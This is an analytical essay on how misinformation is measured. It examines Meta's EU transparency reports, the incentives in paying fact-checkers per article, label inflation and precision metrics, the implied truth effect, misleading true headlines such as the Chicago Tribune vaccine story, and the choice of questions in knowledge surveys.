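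| Period | Posts labelled | Fact-check articles used | Posts per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 40 million | – | – |
| January–June 2024 | 30 million | 150,000 | 200 |
| July–December 2024 | 27 million | 150,000 | 180 |
| July–December 2025 | 17 million | 120,000 | about 140 |

The number of labelled posts fell by more than half. That could mean there was less misinformation to label, or that Meta labelled less of it. The SIMODS researchers found no fall in misinformation on Facebook between spring and October 2025, which is weak evidence against the first explanation. The definition may also have changed, since the latest figure covers only content created in the European Economic Area.

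When fact-checkers rate a post, Meta's software finds identical and nearly identical copies and labels those too, so fact-checkers did not look at all 17 million posts. Business Standard's *Meta Inc displayed warnings on 200 mn pieces of content on Facebook* reports that Meta used 130,000 articles to put warnings on 200 million posts worldwide in the second quarter of 2022, including re-shares, or about 1,500 per article. How similar two posts must be is an engineering decision, so Meta could raise or lower the count substantially without any change in fact-checkers' work. Meta lists no partner for Malta, yet it used more than 13,000 articles to label posts there. The reporting form has a column for the number of posts that fact-checkers reviewed themselves, and Meta entered zero for every country.

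The closest these reports come to measuring an outcome is the share of reshares that people abandon after a warning. In late 2025 it ranged from 28.7% in Romania to 62.4% in Portugal. But people abandon some reshares anyway, and Meta gives no rate for similar posts without a label. An earlier figure, that 95% of users who see a warning don't click through to the post, has the same problem, because most people don't click on most posts. The Code asks for baseline figures to put such numbers in context, and Meta supplied the number of people who use Facebook in the EU, about 263 million a month. Withholding the warning at random from a small share of posts would give a useful baseline. Platforms constantly run this kind of test on their own products.

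Some of the figures look wrong. Meta reports removing over 23,000 ads in Germany for misinformation and related violations, but gives the total removed for any reason as over 21,000. For Estonia, the figures are 2,700 and 700. In Meta's June 2026 update of the report, the summary gives the number of ads removed for misinformation across the region as over 6 million, while the table gives removals under its misinformation and related policies as over 250,000. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found similar inconsistencies outside the Code, where the same platform's counts can differ markedly between the two channels through which the Digital Services Act requires it to report. Regulators presumably don't rely much on these totals, or someone would have noticed the discrepancies sooner.

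### Actions without outcomes

In *Beyond Performative Transparency*, Park and Culloty (2022) coded 1,114 actions from 47 reports on what Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, TikTok and Twitter were doing about COVID-19 disinformation. The companies submitted the reports between August 2020 and April 2021. They gave no outcomes, metrics or results for 68% of the actions, and for 40% it was unclear which region the action applied to. Some actions had nothing to do with COVID-19 or disinformation, and some came straight from press releases.

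The figure describes a voluntary exercise that predates the Digital Services Act. The companies chose their own format, and a stricter form might have produced better answers. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite the figure as though it described reports required by Article 15 of the Act.

Later studies suggest that the form helped only somewhat. Lai and Yadav (2023), in *Operational Reporting in Practice*, coded the first reports under the strengthened 2022 Code and found that only 13% of the measures dealt with impact, meaning a change in how users behaved, with a similar proportion in the next round. Even this standard is generous, since a user who abandons a reshare has not necessarily changed their belief. According to GADMO's *CoP Monitor published*, a separate assessment of the same first reports found quantitative data missing in 58% of cases. These percentages measure different things,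 so they don't form a trend, but no assessment has found that the reports usually measure outcomes. In 2025 the European Digital Media Observatory concluded that the Code "risks remaining performative", according to Euronews (2025).

The share of misinformation that platforms act on is a better measure than the number of labels they apply, and that share is low. The Code of Practice on Disinformation (2024) indicators report found no visible action, such as a label, on 95% of the posts its reviewers judged to be misinformation, though platforms may have quietly reduced the reach of some of those posts. Labels also don't necessarily have consequences for the pages that receive them. What To Fix, a group that studies how platforms pay creators, examined 290 Facebook pages that Meta's partners had fact-checked at least ten times. Meta had invited some of them to earn money from their posts,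 including one with 464 fact-checks against it.

### How Meta paid fact-checkers

Meta started its fact-checking programme in December 2016 and set its scope from the beginning, according to Poynter (2025). Meta's systems flagged suspicious posts, and the partner organisations chose which to check, reported each story and rated each post. Meta then showed those posts to fewer people. PolitiFact, one of the first partners, says the programme focused on claims that the evidence shows are clearly misleading or false.

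Fox News reports that Meta's fact-checking partners often received a payment for each fact-check they published. According to the Dhaka Tribune, Meta pays only for articles linked to a specific post on its platforms, and it doesn't pay for articles about politicians' posts. Partners can still write those, and the news agency AFP regularly does so at its own expense. In its March 2026 report, Meta describes its payments as "based on measurable outcomes". Meta doesn't specify the outcomes, but the tool it gives partners shows them their "output and activity".

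The money matters more to some partners than to others. PolitiFact earned a little over 5% of its 2024 revenue from the programme. Meta planned to cut fees in India by a third to a half for six months, according to The Wire's *Meta to slash fees of fact checking partners in India*.

In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, which affected ten partners. It has replaced the programme with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and other users rate them. Elsewhere the programme continues for now. *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in August 2026, under EU pressure, to fact-check claims about the Spanish border at Ceuta. A month later Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, according to *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*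 (Loupia, 2026). It did not show the notes to the public and kept its professional fact-checkers during the test. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, has asked it not to replace fact-checkers with notes.

Meta defends the change partly by saying that the daily volume of notes in the United States is double that of the old fact-checks. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. This comparison is a little unfair to notes, because AFP chose the list and note writers may be correcting falsehoods that AFP ignored. Still, the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud, and a count of notes doesn't show such omissions.

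### Choosing which claims to check

Paying fact-checkers per article rewards those who write the most articles. Suppose a fact-checker works 40 hours a week, and each fact-check persuades one in ten of the people who believe the claim. A doctored photo of a shark takes two hours to debunk and is believed by 500 people, while a misleading claim about hospital budgets takes 20 hours and is believed by 300,000. In a week, the fact-checker could debunk 20 such photos and correct 1,000 beliefs, or debunk two such budget claims and correct 60,000.

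A fact-checker judged by the number of articles published has reason to prefer claims that are easy to check, that have circulated before (last year's article needs only a new link), or that nobody serious disputes. These fact-checks can all be correct, so an editor who reviewed them one by one would find nothing to object to, even if the checker had chosen the claims to raise the count.

In *From Public Reason to Public Health*, Graves, Bélair-Gagnon and Larsen (2023) describe a "debunking turn", in which fact-checkers around the world moved from politicians' statements towards viral rumours, and partly attribute it to platform partnerships. The shift fits the financial incentive, particularly since Meta wouldn't pay for checks of politicians' posts. But the pandemic also produced many viral rumours worth debunking, so it's hard to say how much of the shift the money explains.

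In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that fact-checkers have no systematic method for choosing statements, so nobody can infer from their ratings how often a politician lies. If two politicians each make ten false statements, and a checker picks eight from the first and two from the second, the first looks four times as dishonest. They also objected to how checkers split a statement into several facts or merge several into one, and to ratings of causal claims and predictions, which the evidence often can't settle. In their view, fact-checkers treat political disputes about ambiguous matters as though one side were lying.

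Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that this went much too far, and that the major American fact-checkers mostly reach the same verdict when they examine the same claim. Uscinski answered in a rejoinder that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since people with the same habits can make the same mistakes. Agreement is still decent evidence that verdicts aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't make the tallies reliable, because two checkers can agree on every claim they both examine and still have chosen an unrepresentative set of claims.

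Two later studies measured how often fact-checkers check the same claims and how often they agree. Lim (2018, *Checking how fact-checkers check*) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that they seldom examined the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as "half true" and "mostly false". Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*) collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had checked. After they adjusted for small differences between the rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

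These studies disagree less than they appear to. Snopes mostly checks viral rumours, which tend to be flatly true or false, while Lim studied political speech. Treating neighbouring ratings as equivalent also removes most of the disagreement that Lim measured. The studies agree that fact-checkers' selections overlap little. In Lee and colleagues' data, the 749 matching pairs account for less than 7% of the articles collected. A fact-checker therefore has far more room to shape its record by choosing claims than by choosing verdicts. The studies also imply that an organisation could improve its agreement rate by avoiding ambiguous claims, which are often the ones where readers most need help.

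### Label inflation

Label inflation is applying a "false", "misleading" or "fact-checked" label more widely than the content warrants, so that a reported number looks better. To use this definition, one needs a written standard for the label, and a judgment of what that standard required on the evidence available at the time. If L is the number of labelled posts and W the number of those that met the standard, then

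excess share = (L − W) / L.

An excess of labels is inflation, rather than just error, when the mistakes tend to improve someone's metric. Even an honest team will drift towards applying too many labels if it hears about every one it missed but never about the ones it shouldn't have applied.

Whether an organization looks better by labeling too many posts or too few depends on how it is measured. If 100 of 1,000 posts deserve a "false" label, an agency that reports its own activity looks busier if it labels 150, while a platform judged by the prevalence of misinformation looks cleaner if it labels 60. Anyone who has to show progress benefits from labeling too many first and too few later. Labeling 150 posts in the first year, under a broad reading of the standard, and 80 in the second, under a strict one, reduces reported misinformation by 47% even though the posts haven't changed.

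A single company can have an incentive both to report more labels and to report fewer, because more labels look like more effort under the EU Code but like more misinformation in a prevalence report. If the same labels fed both figures, each incentive would limit the other. But Meta publishes no prevalence figure for misinformation, so a larger count of labels can't make it look worse on that measure.

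Matching software inflates the count further by applying one article's verdict to many posts. At 140 posts per article, one overconfident verdict produces about 140 mistaken labels, all of which count as activity.

### Hard cases

Satire is false on purpose, and a reader who gets the joke has not been misled. Meta's rules for organic posts handle this sensibly. A post rated "satire" gets a link to the fact-checker's article but no warning label, and it shouldn't enter the count of posts labelled for falsity. The difficulty starts when somebody copies the joke and presents it as news. One of the AFP fact-checks in Mantzarlis's sample concerned accusations of voter fraud in New York that had started as satire. The original didn't warrant a "false" label and the copies did, although to matching software they may be nearly identical. (Meta's policy on ads is stranger. One passage of its March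 2026 report says it prohibits ads with content that fact-checkers have rated "satire" or even "true".)

Opinions are harder to label because people rarely keep them separate from factual claims. "The vaccine mandate was an outrage" can't be false, but "The vaccine mandate was an outrage because the vaccine killed more people than the virus" contains a false claim. A label on the second post is warranted if it addresses the claim about deaths. A label such as "missing context" could be attached to either post, since every opinion leaves something out. Because such a label fits nearly any post, it makes the number of labels easy to inflate.

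Verdicts can also change. In February 2021 Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of falsehoods it removed. On 26 May 2021 it stopped removing the claim, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. PolitiFact had also withdrawn a 2020 fact-check that dismissed the idea of a manipulated virus, saying that its experts' view was now more widely disputed. Official confidence that the claim was false had fallen, but nobody had shown that it was true, and scientists and intelligence agencies went on disagreeing about the origin for years.

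The later reversal doesn't prove that this was label inflation, because the definition depends on the evidence available at the time. In February 2021 there was little evidence that anyone had engineered the virus, but there wasn't enough evidence to rule it out. The claim covered by the rule was also easy to confuse with a different one, that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory. "Unproven" would have been warranted, and "false" was probably too strong. Either way, Facebook's running total of removed misinformation had included those posts, and withdrawing a verdict doesn't lower a count of actions unless someone restates it.

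The problem is worst when a state counts rumours. On 1 January 2020 police in Wuhan announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about a local outbreak of pneumonia. Two days later they reprimanded Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist who had warned former classmates in a private chat that patients from a seafood market had SARS. Li's message was strictly wrong, because the virus was a new relative of SARS, but anyone who believed it would have been better informed than someone who believed the police. China's Supreme People's Court argued in an article in late January that people might have taken precautions earlier if they had listened to this "rumour". Li died of COVID-19 in February, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March.

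China's Ministry of Public Security said that by 21 February 2020 police had handled 5,511 cases of people spreading false information about the epidemic. Some of that information was surely false. But the total would count a fake cure and an accurate warning alike, and when "rumour" means whatever the authorities haven't confirmed, it measures suppression. The public could then be less accurately informed when the count is higher, particularly if doctors keep quiet after reading about the eight people Wuhan police reprimanded for spreading rumours about the outbreak.

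### Precision as a counterweight

The obvious remedy for inflated label counts is to report how many labels are correct. Meta has done something similar since late 2025 for posts that break its rules. According to Meta's *Precision*, reviewers re-examine a sample of the posts Meta has acted on, and precision is the share that broke a rule, or one minus the excess share. Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. By the middle of 2026 the figure was about 91–92%, which means about one action in twelve was a mistake.

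Meta reported removing over 3.4 million posts in the European Economic Area in late 2025 for health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour or interference with voting. Users appealed about 3,000 of these removals, and Meta restored 2,081 posts. The error rate is 0.06% if restored posts are divided by all removals, and about two-thirds if they are divided by appealed removals. Neither rate is believable, because hardly anyone appeals and those who do tend to have a good case. If Meta's general precision (the share of its removals that are correct) applied here, around 300,000 of these removals would have been mistakes.

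A platform can easily game precision by acting only on the obvious cases. Suppose 1,000 posts break a rule, 300 of them blatantly and 700 subtly. If the platform targets only the blatant ones, it catches all 300 and removes 3 posts that don't break the rule, for a precision of 99%. If it also targets the subtle ones, it catches the other 700 but wrongly removes another 175 posts. Precision falls to 85%, although the platform now catches every violation instead of 30% of them.

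Since January 2025, Meta has narrowed its enforcement, concentrating on severe violations and using automated systems more selectively. Its stated aim was to reduce mistakes, and users benefit from fewer wrongful removals. The change should raise precision whether or not Meta has become better at judging any given post. Measuring the downside would require recall, the share of violating posts that the platform acts on. Prevalence is a partial substitute, since it should increase when Meta stops removing violations. For nudity or violence, then, precision and prevalence can be checked against each other reasonably well. For misinformation there is no prevalence figure, and the precision figure covers breaches of Meta's own rules, which most fact-checked posts don't break.

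Precision also doesn't measure whether the rule itself is sound. Reviewers in Wuhan who checked whether each suppressed message was unconfirmed by the authorities could have reported a precision of 100%, even if some of the messages were true.

### Effects on posts without labels

Labels can also affect belief in everything around them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, proposed that when some false headlines carry a warning, readers take the absence of one as a sign that a headline has passed a check. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If t is the share of posts that are true, q is the chance that a false post gets a label, and true posts never get one, then

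probability that an unlabelled post is true = t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − q)).

If 60% of posts are true, a reader who thinks fact-checkers catch half of all false posts should give an unlabelled post a 75% chance of being true. If fact-checkers actually catch only 5%, the correct figure is 61%. Readers who overestimate coverage therefore trust unlabelled posts too much, and a press release about 17 million labels seems likely to encourage that mistake.

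Pennycook and colleagues tested the idea on Americans recruited online. In a study with 5,271 participants, warnings modestly reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them and slightly raised belief in those that didn't. A second study asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, the share fell to 16.1% for those headlines and rose to 36.2% for the other false ones. Adding "true" labels to some accurate headlines eliminated this increase, presumably because people no longer took a missing label to mean that a headline had passed a fact-check.

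On those numbers, labels reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about 32% of them. This threshold is a rough guide at best, since readers would probably infer less from a missing label if labels were rare. But the finding that platforms had visibly acted on 5% of misinformation is still concerning, because 5% is far below the threshold.

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) did not find the implied truth effect. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, an experiment with 2,994 Americans, a "disputed" tag reduced the share who thought a false headline accurate from about 29% to 19%, and a "rated false" tag reduced it to 16%. Neither tag changed belief in untagged headlines, true or false. The effect on belief was small even in the larger study, so Clayton and colleagues could easily have missed it. The effect probably exists and is modest, at least for belief.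 The experiments that Martel and Rand pooled don't establish how it works on a real platform, because they put warnings on a higher proportion of false posts than any platform manages.

Efforts to counter misinformation can also reduce belief in true news. Clayton and colleagues also showed some participants a general warning about misleading articles, which lowered belief in both true and false headlines. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three interventions reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones.

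Even a small loss of trust in true news can matter, because most of the news people see is true. Suppose someone sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a campaign lowers belief in the false ones by 10 percentage points and in the true ones by 3. On average, the campaign removes half a false belief and nearly three true ones. Researchers who asked only about the false stories would count the campaign as a success.

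Mistaken labels do this kind of harm more directly. Freeze, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021), in *Fake Claims of Fake News*, warned some participants that an accurate news report was misleading. The warning made the report less credible to them and led them to discard correct information from it. Labeling true posts therefore inflates the count and can also make readers less accurate.

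## True statements that mislead

Fact-checkers and platform reviewers mostly look for false posts, but a post can misinform people without saying anything false. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) describes the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 American election, which said that military ballots had turned up in the trash and that most of them were votes for Donald Trump. Both claims were true, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. A reader could easily conclude that somebody was destroying Trump's votes in large numbers.

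A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts, whoever reads it. A statement is misleading if ordinary readers would draw a false conclusion from it. Whether they would depends on what they already know and how much of a post they read. A statement causes false belief if someone who sees it ends up more wrong than before.

A statement often has one of these properties without the others. A post claiming the moon landing was faked is false, but it causes little new false belief if everyone who sees it already agrees. The ballot headline was misleading, but it did not harm readers who clicked through and saw the number nine. Li Wenliang's warning about SARS in Wuhan was strictly false, but it would have left people better informed.

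Public accuracy depends only on what people end up believing, so the harm a set of posts does to it is

harm = sum over all posts of (views × average false belief caused per view).

A narrow prevalence figure sets the second factor to 1 for every false post and 0 for every true one, so it tracks harm only if false posts are about equally persuasive and true posts never mislead anyone.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

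Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to estimate both factors in a 2024 *Science* study of COVID-19 vaccine stories. In randomised experiments, thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and said whether they intended to get the vaccine. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), one quality reliably predicted a headline's effect: how far it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that circulated widely on Facebook from January to March 2021. They combined each prediction with the number of users who had seen the link.

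Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view than unflagged links, but they received a tiny share of the views. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that they received 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. They lowered the intention to get the vaccine by 0.05 percentage points, averaged over Facebook's roughly 233 million American users. Unflagged stories implying that the vaccine was harmful received hundreds of millions of views and lowered that intention by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

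The flagged links received about 0.037 views per user, and false claims lowered intentions by 1.5 points. Multiplying the two gives 0.056 points, close to the smaller published figure.

One *Chicago Tribune* headline received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. It reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. This was true, and the article made clear that the cause of death was uncertain. But some people would die soon after vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless. If 10 million people with a one in 1,000 chance of dying in any given year all got an injection of salt water, about 380 of them would die within two weeks, enough for a newspaper to run a true story about a different death every day for a year.

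These estimates suggest that the prevalence of misinformation is a poor target. Flagged links account for about 2% of the combined effect (0.05 of 2.33 points). If Facebook had halved views of these links, it could have reported half as much vaccine misinformation, but the estimated effect would have fallen by only about 1%.

### How far to trust the ratio

The ratio of 46 compares flagged links with unflagged ones, not false stories with true ones, and fact-checkers miss many false stories. Websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, 17 times the share that flagged links received, and some of their unflagged stories were presumably false. If every one of those views had been of a false story as persuasive as the false claims in the experiments, false stories would account for about 0.9 of the 2.33 points, and the ratio would fall below 2. This assumption is extreme,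 because even these websites publish accurate stories, but the true ratio of misleading to false could be well below 46.

Flagged links also had few views partly because Facebook limited their spread, as Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024) points out. Facebook announced in December 2020 that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to vaccine misinformation in general. If enforcement cut the views of flagged links by 90%, the ratio without enforcement would have been about 4.6. So the study doesn't show that false claims would do little harm if platforms stopped policing them.

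The method assumes that headlines affect people in a Facebook feed as they do in a survey, and that their effects can be added together. The tenth story about a death after vaccination probably has less effect than the first, so the figure for unflagged stories is probably too high. Even if it were four times too high, the ratio would still be about 11. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) avoids extrapolating from headlines by combining geolocated anti-vaccine tweets with county data on vaccinations and cases, but it covers Twitter rather than Facebook.

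A bigger problem here is that the study measured intentions instead of beliefs. An accurate headline about a real side effect could put people off a vaccine while leaving them better informed, and this method would count that as harm. Many people who saw the *Tribune* headline probably did come to overestimate the danger, but a change in their intention to get vaccinated doesn't prove that they did.

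The researchers also made what Allen called a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate that 3 million more Americans might have got the vaccine if they hadn't seen these stories. A fall of 2.28 points among 233 million users is about 5.3 million people, so the estimate implies that a little over half of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations. There is some reason to doubt this. Thomas Wood, a political scientist who has run several experiments on corrections, told the journalist who wrote the Pulitzer Center article that correcting false beliefs works quite well but doesn't change whether people get vaccinated.

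### Substitution

When platforms penalise false claims, people who want to persuade others have a reason to switch to selective truths, insinuation and coded language. Suppose a false post puts 15 of every 1,000 viewers off a vaccine, and a true but misleading one puts off 5. If the platform cuts the reach of false posts by 80%, the false post will put off only 3 people for every 1,000 it would have reached before. An activist who cares about results will then switch to the misleading post, which still puts off 5. The account's prevalence of false posts falls to zero, but the harm falls by only two-thirds, so the prevalence figure overstates the benefit of the penalty.

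In 2023 the economist Tom Cunningham offered a reason to expect more of this. A message's internal properties depend only on its content, such as whether a photo shows nudity, while its external properties depend on facts outside the message, such as whether a headline is true or whether a photo came from a camera. Cunningham expected AI classifiers to detect internal properties about as well as people do, which would make plain violations very rare even if the people posting them had the same classifiers. For external properties, he expected motivated senders to outpace the platforms by adjusting their lies and fakes until nothing in the message revealed the deception.

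Cunningham also predicted a rise in context-specific violations, which look harmless to the average person but have a prohibited meaning for their intended audience. Most people might read a post about "globalists" as a complaint about trade, while its intended readers take it as an attack on Jews. He expected the rise in coded posts to be smaller than the fall in explicit ones, as long as coded language has some drawback for the sender. He thought platforms could catch many coded posts by telling reviewers more about the audience, or by choosing reviewers who know the community. But he suspected that some platforms care more about being seen to restrict harmful content than about preventing harm. A prevalence target would make this worse, because a reviewer who misses the coded meaning records the post as harmless.

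Misleading truths are hard for a classifier in both ways. For example, whether the ballot headline misleads depends on a fact it omits and on what its readers assume.

Facebook Marketplace provides clear evidence of substitution, though it concerns guns rather than misinformation. When Facebook banned gun listings, sellers listed gun cases instead, on the understanding that the case stood for a gun. When Facebook banned the cases too, sellers listed gun stickers.

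It is still mostly a prediction that penalizing misinformation leads people to substitute misleading true claims for false ones. Anti-vaccine groups commonly post true claims selected to make vaccines look bad. Kate Starbird, a researcher at the University of Washington, told the Pulitzer Center that disinformation campaigns often selectively amplify news items that are mostly or entirely true. But these examples don't show that penalties caused the tactic, since propagandists used selective truths long before platforms employed fact-checkers.

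The vaccine study isn't evidence of substitution either, because the *Tribune* presumably wanted clicks and wasn't trying to evade a fact-checker. When a platform suppresses false posts, misleading ones make up a larger share of what remains, even if no one posts differently. In Europe, the share of "problematic" posts on Facebook rose sharply during 2025, while the narrower misinformation figure barely changed. Substitution could produce that pattern, but so could an increase in hate speech. Individual accounts that switched from false posts to misleading true ones soon after a rule change would be more convincing evidence.

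### The case for a narrow definition

Substitution makes it harder to decide what a measure of misinformation should count. The problem can be set out as an argument:

1. A measure can count only verifiably false content, or it can count misleading content as well.
2. Reviewers can apply "verifiably false" fairly consistently, but it leaves out much of the content that misinforms people.
3. "Misleading" covers that content, but reviewers have to judge what a post implies and which context it lacks, so the result depends on who they are.
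4. People who want to move the figure can exploit missing coverage by posting selective truths, and they can exploit reviewers' discretion by influencing the labels.
5. So either definition leaves something to exploit.

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, describes a similar dilemma in *Dan Williams on Misinformation*, an interview with Mounk. On a narrow definition, he says, misinformation is rare and mostly reaches people who already agree with it. A 2020 paper in *Science Advances* gives some support to the claim that it is rare, finding that fabricated news made up only 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. On a broad definition, misinformation is common and influential, but respectable institutions also produce plenty of it. Mounk's example is a study of flood risk in New York that, as he recalls, a magazine illustrated with the Empire State Building underwater.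 Fact-checkers rarely address such cases, and Williams thinks this selectivity increases distrust, especially on the political right.

Williams doesn't deny that true statements can do harm. In *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (2022), he had already argued that worrying about misinformation distracts from more important ways of misleading people. He objects when experts present their judgments about misleading content as objective findings, or when policymakers enforce those judgments, but not when citizens or journalists use the word "misinformation" loosely.

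Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that without a reliable way to tell true from false, a finding about who believes misinformation may really be about who believes things that researchers dislike. They want anyone who calls content misleading to define the word and show that the content misleads people. The researchers themselves, they note, presumably weren't misled. They also prefer modest descriptions, such as "disputed by fact-checkers".

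This is good advice, but they overstate part of their argument when they claim that nobody would believe an "unambiguously false" statement because everyone would see that it was false. People believe plenty of things they could disprove in a minute, because they never check.

### The case for a broad definition

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reply to scholars who think misinformation is too rare to matter or doesn't affect what people do. They argue that it influences important beliefs and behaviour, and that its prevalence is more than negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions". Sander van der Linden, a co-author, argues in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) that looking only at wild conspiracy theories misses the point. People see far more misinformation once the definition includes claims that take a kernel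 of truth out of context.

In a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation experts, more than half at least tended to agree that clickbait headlines count as misinformation. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association uses the *Tribune* story as a prime example. But Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Pulitzer Center that calling that story misinformation isn't useful.

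The vaccine estimates are probably the best argument for the broad definition. Even if the ratio is several times too high, counting only flagged links would miss most of the effect. Under a narrow rule, senders would also know exactly which misleading content won't be counted.

Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, argue that misinformation appeals to people because of deeper problems, such as polarisation and mistrust, so removing it wouldn't necessarily change how they behave. But they accept that it shapes which specific false beliefs people hold, such as that vaccines cause autism. For measuring public accuracy, this matters more than whether misinformation changes behaviour, because a false belief makes people less accurate even if nobody acts on it.

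### Whether the dilemma holds

Some definitions fall between these two. A National Academies committee on science misinformation chose one that covers what information "asserts or implies", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Misinformation?*. SIMODS similarly counts posts that state or clearly imply a false claim. This catches some insinuation, but reviewers have to decide how clear an implication must be. Science Feedback gives the example of an X post insinuating that Jewish and Ukrainian people secretly control the Polish government. Fact-checkers labelled it borderline, so it didn't count towards the misinformation figure, although the insinuation was false.

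Extending the definition of misinformation from implied claims to whole narratives can sweep in true claims along with false ones. In *Misinformation Mistakes*, Winsberg warns against accepting or rejecting a set of claims as a whole when the evidence for each is quite different. A narrative about the dangers of vaccines might include both the claim that they contain microchips and reports of real side effects. A reviewer who labels every post that supports the narrative will label some accurate and useful posts.

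Much of the reviewers' discretion comes from guessing what readers will conclude, which researchers can find out by asking readers. They could show the ballot headline to half of a random sample and then ask everyone how many ballots turned up in the trash. If people who saw the headline gave answers further from nine than people who didn't, the headline misled them. This is the demonstration that Uscinski and colleagues ask for, and it would apply the same test to a newspaper's headline as to an activist's. It could also show that readers aren't misled by a headline that sounds misleading.

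Testing every headline like this would be far too expensive. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% in the share of people who believe something false takes about 6,500 people in each group, or 13,000 per headline. Allen and colleagues instead tested some headlines and predicted the effects of the rest. That works well for research, but a platform that used the predictions to penalise headlines would create a new proxy, and editors would learn to write headlines that scored as harmless but still put people off.

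Tests of single headlines also can't detect the kind of campaign Starbird describes, in which each story has little effect but a hundred of them leave a false impression. And some disputes have no factual answer to test. Posts about crimes by immigrants may lead readers to believe that immigrants commit more crime than other people, which appears to be false in the United States, and a survey can detect that belief. But the posts may also persuade readers that these crimes deserve more attention, which isn't a factual error.

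So the dilemma is a serious problem for anyone labeling posts one at a time, and a smaller one for anyone measuring what people believe afterwards. Measuring beliefs moves some of the discretion to whoever writes the questions. People who had seen the *Tribune* headline would have done better than those who hadn't if asked whether the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating the doctor's death, but probably worse if asked how likely the vaccine was to kill a healthy adult.

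## Choosing the questions in a knowledge survey

A survey could therefore find that people who saw the *Tribune* headline were better or worse informed than everyone else, depending on which of those two questions it asked. Any knowledge score similarly depends on both the population and the item pool, which is the full set of questions from which a test is drawn. A claim such as "the public gets 60% of questions right" means very little unless it specifies the questions.

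The score is a weighted average,

K = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is the share of people who answer one question correctly and the weights add up to 1. Most surveys give all their questions equal weight, which looks neutral. But they also give a weight of zero to every fact they don't ask about.

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of respondents. Suppose the share of people who answer correctly varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points. A random draw of 12 questions then has a margin of error of about 11 points, however many people answer them. Interviewing 1,000 people instead of the whole population adds a margin of about 3 points. As with the SIMODS keywords, most of the error from the draw cancels out in comparisons between years if the survey repeats the same questions.

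### Why there is no neutral list

Facts can be counted in endlessly many ways, which makes it hard to solve the problem by sampling questions at random from a complete list of facts. Someone who knows that France has about 68 million people also knows that it has more than 60 million, more than 50 million and more people than Belgium. This could be counted as one piece of knowledge or as a thousand.

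The philosopher David Miller showed in the 1970s that the number of mistakes someone makes depends on how the questions are framed. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann thinks it is cold, rainy and windy, and Bob thinks it is cold, dry and still. If a survey asks whether it is hot, whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, Ann makes one mistake and Bob makes three. Now suppose the survey replaces the last two questions with "Is it either hot and rainy or cold and dry?" and "Is it either hot and windy or cold and still?" The correct answer to both is yes. Bob says yes to both and is wrong only about the heat, while Ann is wrong on all three questions. Neither has changed their mind, and each person's answers to one set of questions can be worked out from their answers to the other.

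Nobody would put Miller's second set of questions in a survey, because they are contrived. But rejecting them means judging that some facts are more natural or more important than others, and a survey designer has to make that judgment for every topic. Suppose that people in one region answer 80% of health questions and 40% of government questions correctly, while people in another region answer 60% and 70% correctly. The second region leads by 65% to 60% if the two topics have equal weight, but the first leads by 70% to 62.5% if health counts three times as much as government.

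The 62.5% in the equal-weight comparison is based on the assumption that the easier questions help only the first region, raising its health score from 80% to 85%, as might happen if they matched the experience of people there. The ranking is certain to stay the same, whichever questions and weights are chosen, only when one population does better on every question in the pool.

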